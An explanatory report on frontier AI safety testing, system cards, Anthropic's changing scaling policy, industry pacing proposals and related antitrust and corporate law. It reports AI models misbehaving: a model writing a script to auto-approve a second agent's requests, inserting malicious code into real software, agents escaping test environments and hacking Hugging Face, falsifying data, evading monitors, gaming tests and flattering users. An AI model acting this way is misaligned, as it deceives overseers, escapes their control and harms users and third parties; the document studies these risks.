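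| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release |

Since September 2024, no tester in the table has worked on a model for more than three weeks. Testing time hasn't fallen steadily, and METR had six days with o1-preview but three weeks with GPT-5 almost a year later. It first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, the only case since 2024 that could have met the EU's 20 working days.

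The table covers only models for which someone published a time, and the testers did different jobs. The experts OpenAI recruited in 2022 explored an unfamiliar system by hand, while SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, could run tests it had already prepared. Testers also don't always get the same model the public gets. METR spent its week on an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. An earlier version of Mythos Preview behaved unusually aggressively in a simulated business, and Anthropic wrote that it regretted being unable to give the testing firm Andon Labs the final version.

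Testers who get access to a model shortly before its release may not have time to assess it formally. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and, according to miclchen, had less time than that for testing. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic released the model on or close to schedule without this assessment.

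A delayed release doesn't guarantee outside testers more time either. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay was public by 10 August and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, yet Apollo's testing lasted three days. OpenAI may have needed the rest of the time to build safeguards, and may not have had a near-final version until late August.

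Safety concerns may explain UK AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after a model under test tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. A person rejected the code and investigators found no harm, but Anthropic then had a safety reason to restrict testing as well as a commercial one.

### The report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days

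Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allows for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

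The comparison is between OpenAI's longest known testing period and its shortest, and METR had at least 15 days with o3 in the same month. The general trend still matches the table. OpenAI's reply explains only part of that trend, because automation doesn't speed up trials with human participants or the design of tests for abilities that no earlier model had.

Some automated tests are slow too. One of Anthropic's outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas behind the solution. Anthropic reported that the model missed the fifth partly for lack of time, because such experiments are slow to run. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A company that stops such a test early may conclude that its model is less capable, and so safer, than it is.

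### Safeguards, approval and the system card

Once testers have found what a model can do, the developer adds safeguards. Many are classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. If the developer changes the safeguards after testers have tried to break them, someone needs to test them again.

That second test is easily dropped because it comes last. UK AISI could not verify that OpenAI's final safeguards worked before GPT-5.5 was released, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that other red teamers it had engaged confirmed the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had only its account to rely on.

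The decision to release rests mainly with the company. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about the risks. At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. Outsiders cannot see how long these people had to read the evidence or which objections they rejected.

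Government officials have also begun to look at some models before they are released. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 under a voluntary arrangement, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*.

The developer then publishes the system card, which usually summarises the outside testers' findings. Testers can also publish their own reports, but they often need the developer's permission. METR had to get OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR wrote that the approval requirement had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

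A card written in a hurry may need correcting after release. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and to expand its warning that finding no failures didn't prove the model reliable. Two weeks later it corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. OpenAI was right to publish the changes, but people who began using Astra before the first revision had to rely on the less careful version.

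Other developers have released models before publishing a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. Google described the release as experimental and said it had already tested the model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but until it appears, outsiders can't tell whether a particular test was run.

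### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

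OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The company believes using these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so the company had to weigh a vague warning against good results. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

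The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and had used the same kind of rating to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the trial. Users' approval also brings in revenue, so a company has a commercial reason to give it more weight than a tester's unease.

OpenAI might have avoided the mistake by spending a week finding out what was bothering the expert testers, since the problem became obvious after two days of public use. Another week of the same tests would probably have given the same result.

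OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and users seem happy. It also added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise addresses the actual mistake, although OpenAI's managers still decide how serious testers' concerns must be to block a release.

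Flattery may have gone unnoticed partly because companies study their models more than they study how their products affect people. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Their count stops in March 2025 and leaves out system cards and unpublished work, so the companies may have done more of this research than it suggests.

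### Testing before a company uses its own model

A developer's staff often use a new model for weeks before the public does. Anthropic used to let its staff use a snapshot as soon as it had passed the tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check, during which specialists ran about a dozen kinds of test and only a small group could use the model. The model passed, and staff across the company could use it from 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

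The check missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one case, which its monitoring caught, the model started a second agent and wrote a script that automatically approved all of that agent's requests. Anthropic concluded that the check had included too few long tasks, and that the one-day limit had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

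A model can also cause harm before anyone has approved it for internal use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into internal systems and hacked Hugging Face during testing, and that Anthropic and Meta have reported models escaping from their test environments. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then restricts access for an initial period.

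Waiting at this stage also has a drawback for the developer, because its own programmers and researchers have to work without their best tool. But customers don't see the delay, and outsiders wouldn't notice if the company shortened the check.

### Would more days have helped?

If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, testers have to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Automation makes that many runs possible for short tasks. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran one simulated research task 30,000 times. The model falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of the 20,000 where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do.

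Long tasks are harder to automate because each run takes more time and the simulation has to stay believable for hours. More days of testing would help with these tasks. They would also have helped Apollo develop its experiments for Opus 4.6 and UK AISI check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

Tests help much less when a model recognises that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Given this level of awareness and the short time available for testing, Apollo believed that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

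A model that recognises it is being tested can also look worse than it is. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation with apparent internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra broke the exercise's intended limits in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, so it might not have attacked real ones. But UK AISI pointed out that other developers' models had attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were fake.

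Developers can partly deal with this by examining a model's internal activity. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview and found signs that the model was considering the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic could also suppress those signals and rerun the tests. Outside testers usually see only a model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning, so they can't run these checks even with more time.

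METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

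### When models improve faster than tests

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Because AI already contributes to its research, the company warned, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

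Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning would be weak evidence by itself. But Anthropic had described specific problems of this kind in the Mythos Preview card in April. It said that it had found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and that it relied increasingly on subjective judgement because the model had become too capable for many of its tests.

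On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some sources worried that rewarding models for passing tests teaches the models to game the tests and get around restrictions. Others pointed to models that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Sources also described tests in which the models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

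Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some of these employees think the companies can fix the problems, while others want them to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But OpenAI had already published results that support part of what the employees said. Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try.

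OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, as Anthropic has already done with one model. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

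When a company uses a model only internally, testers have no launch deadline. But companies mostly arrange outside testing and publish system cards for launches, so a company that never releases its strongest model could use it for months without either.

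## Safety policies, their exceptions and attempts to slow down together

A developer's safety framework can cover models that never reach customers. Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any it has analysed before. But Anthropic makes that decision itself, and it can change the rule.

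### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. One is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models that can do this, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters on dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users are exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic says it expects to keep this promise whatever its competitors do.

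The threshold for automated AI research is much harder to apply. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubled speed means two years of progress in one. For example, if better chips and methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, they would have to make it about 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

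In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not meet this second test, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks from its models are acceptable. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, which has to explain why the models' benefits justify those risks. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can also ask for a review at any time.

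The same two executives propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

### When a rival is less careful

Suppose five companies sell models that could help terrorists, and the chance of an attack is 10% a year if any of the models lacks safeguards, but 2% if all five have them. While the other four companies have no safeguards, each can truthfully say that adding them to its own model wouldn't reduce the risk. Developers call this an argument from marginal risk, meaning the danger one company adds to what others already cause. All five can make this argument at once, which leaves the public with an extra eight percentage points of risk.

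OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allowed for this argument in their 2025 frameworks. Under its April framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February framework set a looser condition. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them could depend on whether other developers adopted them too. No particular rival's release was required.

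Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and lists the situations in which it will delay a model anyway.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
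| All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

One careless competitor is enough to put Anthropic in the last row. The first row may seldom apply either, because Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also concedes it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

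In the last row of the table, Anthropic must also get approval for the Risk Report from both its board and the trust if it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but this is only a statement of intent.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the policy could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still included the promise, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

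Anthropic had already loosened several details of its safety policy by then, and it lists the changes publicly (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, after finishing its latest round of assessments three days late, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

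Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are convincing. It argued, for instance, that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. It also added requirements over the same period, including the first threshold for automated AI research. But a company that writes its own rules can find good reasons to relax those that are about to apply, and outsiders have trouble telling these reasons from excuses.

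Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier it had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the automated-research thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. The new version dropped the commitment to pause even if others did not. Anthropic said that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

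The argument is sound if a pause would not affect anyone else. But in repeated races, a company can have good reason to be careful when it expects its rivals to be careful in return, and a firm promise helps to create that expectation. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any rival had forced it to, which gave the others less reason to make one.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In the discussion of the post on the LessWrong forum, one commenter objected that the old text was clearly unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

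Both are partly right. Anthropic did have a way out before February, but to use it the company would have had to announce, in the middle of a race, that it was lowering its safeguards because of a competitor. The prospect of that embarrassment gave the promise some force. Anthropic can now go ahead without breaking a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later, but concluded that Anthropic would now rely on its own judgment of which arguments are reasonable.

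In exchange, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish more, namely the Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company is even without a policy.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the research and advocacy non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision as evidence. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

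The charge about February is accurate, since Anthropic did give up its promise to pause alone. Comparing the company with other developers gives a mixed answer to the larger question of whether this makes it unsafe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and the software company Cohere came last with 8%.

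The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and gave each a weight. They scored every company on every criterion and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. A company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would get 54%, so the low marks aren't simply the result of impossible standards.

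All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warned could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, much higher than the others, and the median was zero.

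These scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. The study dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic would probably lose marks today on its pause commitment and gain some for its Risk Reports.

Anthropic's reasoning in February is a partial answer to the statement. The company gave a more practical answer twelve days after the statement appeared, when Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else.

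### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In a July 2026 letter, employees of American frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees signed it. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

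On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models, because AI was starting to speed up the building of better AI and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. In that incident, about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet.

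He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act alone, so experiments on them revealed little about dangerous systems. He now thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
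2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this let others watch the company but did not slow it down. Mowshowitz later wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators less than the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That would give Accenture much more to lose from a harsh report than METR, which takes no fees.

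Altman and Musk publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared. According to Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Bloomberg had reported the day before that Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. If every company waits for the others, a slowdown may never happen, even if all their leaders sincerely favour one.

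Critics have also asked why Anthropic should have a say in the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning. A slowdown that kept every developer in its current position would benefit the leader. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

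### What Anthropic did alone

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by January. Anthropic had already disclosed in its listing documents a training delay of more than a month over the security of its models, possibly the same one.

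Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It continued smaller research projects during the delay, so it may lose less than six weeks of progress. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a developer that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

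Amodei also wants a law that stops developers from using a much more capable model to build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. This would give human researchers time to study the new model. Anthropic is testing a shorter wait of 14 days on itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

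Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that a listed company can announce a short delay without losing value, since it covers only one day's trading. The essay also described how Claude had helped the company replace outside software with its own, which investors may have read as a sign of future sales.

In its S-1, Anthropic reportedly said that pacing has to be industry-wide. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary". Investors could expect from the first statement that Anthropic would not fall far behind, while the second could lead a worried member of the public to expect that it would if safety required it. The two statements are consistent only if the necessary time is short. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, the shorter period that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk, and he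 has never promised to wait that long while competitors continue.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This requirement resembles Anthropic's old policy, but would apply to the whole industry.

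Such a system needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to The Next Web. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. To calculate it, testers take the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, find their geometric mean, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

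Perplexity is an appealing measure because it takes little compute to calculate and doesn't become useless when models solve every task in a test, as Mythos Preview did with Anthropic's hacking challenges.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

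Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to game their tests, so the limit could make matters worse. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several. Amodei instead proposes that a qualified government agency set capability thresholds, but he has not suggested any values, so his proposal has not yet drawn the same kind of criticism.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

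Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement among companies to release better models more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to protect such an agreement if a court considers it a plain restriction of output. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own release timetable. That approach would still leave companies under pressure to release quickly.

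Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than most people would expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the law assumes that competition is good, so companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for pacing depends on much the same argument.

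#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

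The suit looks weak on the facts made public so far. Executives who say they like an idea have not necessarily agreed to carry it out, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. A signed pact with limits and dates would be much easier to challenge in court. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million.

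Any company can legally promise to pause on its own, as Anthropic did until it withdrew that promise in February, because a pause decided alone involves no agreement with other companies. But the law creates difficulties for coordinated restraint, which is the kind Anthropic says would work.

#### A waiver or guidance

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

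Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies might use it to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these responses. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts. Most of them also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

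In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't exchange prices, plans or other commercial secrets. Similar guidance could cover AI developers that warn each other about dangerous behaviour or test each other's models. It would help less with coordinating the pace of development, because competitors are supposed to decide release dates, training budgets and the speed of progress separately.

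Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, so guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' case, although judges might give the agencies' view some weight. An exemption passed by Congress could block such suits, but it could also protect a real cartel. If developers were allowed to discuss release dates for safety reasons, they might also use those discussions to delay price cuts or keep a cheaper competitor from meeting their standards.

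A law that set the pace for every developer would avoid this problem, because companies could obey it without having to agree among themselves. Amodei prefers this route, since a law would also bind developers that refuse to cooperate. But he expects legislation to take time and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. Until Congress acts, only the companies that follow his advice take on the legal risk.

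## What non-profit and public-benefit status change in law

Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy but not the law on what directors owe and to whom. In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated sets that law, even if the company operates elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Delaware, as most large listed American companies do. Organisations can incorporate there as ordinary corporations, public benefit corporations (PBCs) or non-profit corporations.

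### The three forms compared

| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC | Delaware charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom directors serve | Shareholders, over the long term | A balance of shareholders' money, people the company affects and a stated public benefit | The charity's purpose |
| Who may own it and profit | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody |
| Who can sue directors for neglecting this duty | Any shareholder | Holders of 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, of $2 million in shares if that is less | Mainly the state attorney general |
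| What it must report | Accounts, which are public if it is listed | The same, plus a statement on its public benefit at least every two years | A yearly tax filing that anyone can read |
| How it can give up the status | Board proposal and majority vote to become a PBC | Board proposal and majority vote, unless its charter asks for more | Its assets must stay in charitable use, and the attorney general can object |

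Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in profit and spare the public $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would have had to pay $200 million. Directors of an ordinary corporation can count the $200 million but not the other $1.8 billion. To them the delay looks like a $300 million loss, and they need another business reason to justify it, such as the company's reputation. Directors of a public-benefit corporation may count the whole $2 billion and delay, or they may decide that the shareholders' loss matters more and release the model. Directors of a charity must ask which choice better serves its purpose, and lost profit matters only to the extent that the charity could have used the money for that purpose.

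Frazier compares a charity's purpose to a contract with the state: the organisation gets benefits such as tax exemption and in return must keep to its stated mission. Courts in Delaware and California can also consider what an organisation's leaders have said about the mission elsewhere. In 2019, for example, Greg Brockman said on a podcast that OpenAI's goal wasn't to build AGI itself but to make sure it went well for the world. Frazier thinks such remarks have legal weight.

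Attorneys general enforce these purposes. Delaware's attorney general described a "long and intensive negotiation" with OpenAI over its 2025 reorganisation (Delaware News, 2025). But Frazier doubts that state officials in general still have the resources or political will to hold companies to account.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interest above profit, and that the default rules for a public benefit corporation (PBC) would end that duty. Hedley was right about the default rules, but OpenAI's PBC later adopted a stricter rule, under which its directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

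### What the statute asks of a PBC

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The current rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law, printed in full in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same law as an ordinary corporation.

A PBC has to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The benefit can be almost anything that helps, or reduces harm to, someone other than the shareholders. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Willison (2026) found from copies of the company's charters that the wording has changed since 2021, when it referred to humanity's "cultural,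 social and technological improvement". Both versions commit Anthropic to developing advanced AI, so its directors could cite the benefit to justify a release as easily as a delay.

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance profit, the people affected and the stated benefit, but the law does not weight or rank these three interests.

At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the goals and measures and assesses the company's success, and nobody has to audit the result. A developer could measure its benefit to humanity by counting the scientists who use its model, and it wouldn't have to report how long it tested that model. The company can also keep the statement from the public unless its charter or bylaws require publication. This hardly matters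 for a listed company such as Anthropic, because anyone can become a shareholder, and so receive the statement, for little more than $100.

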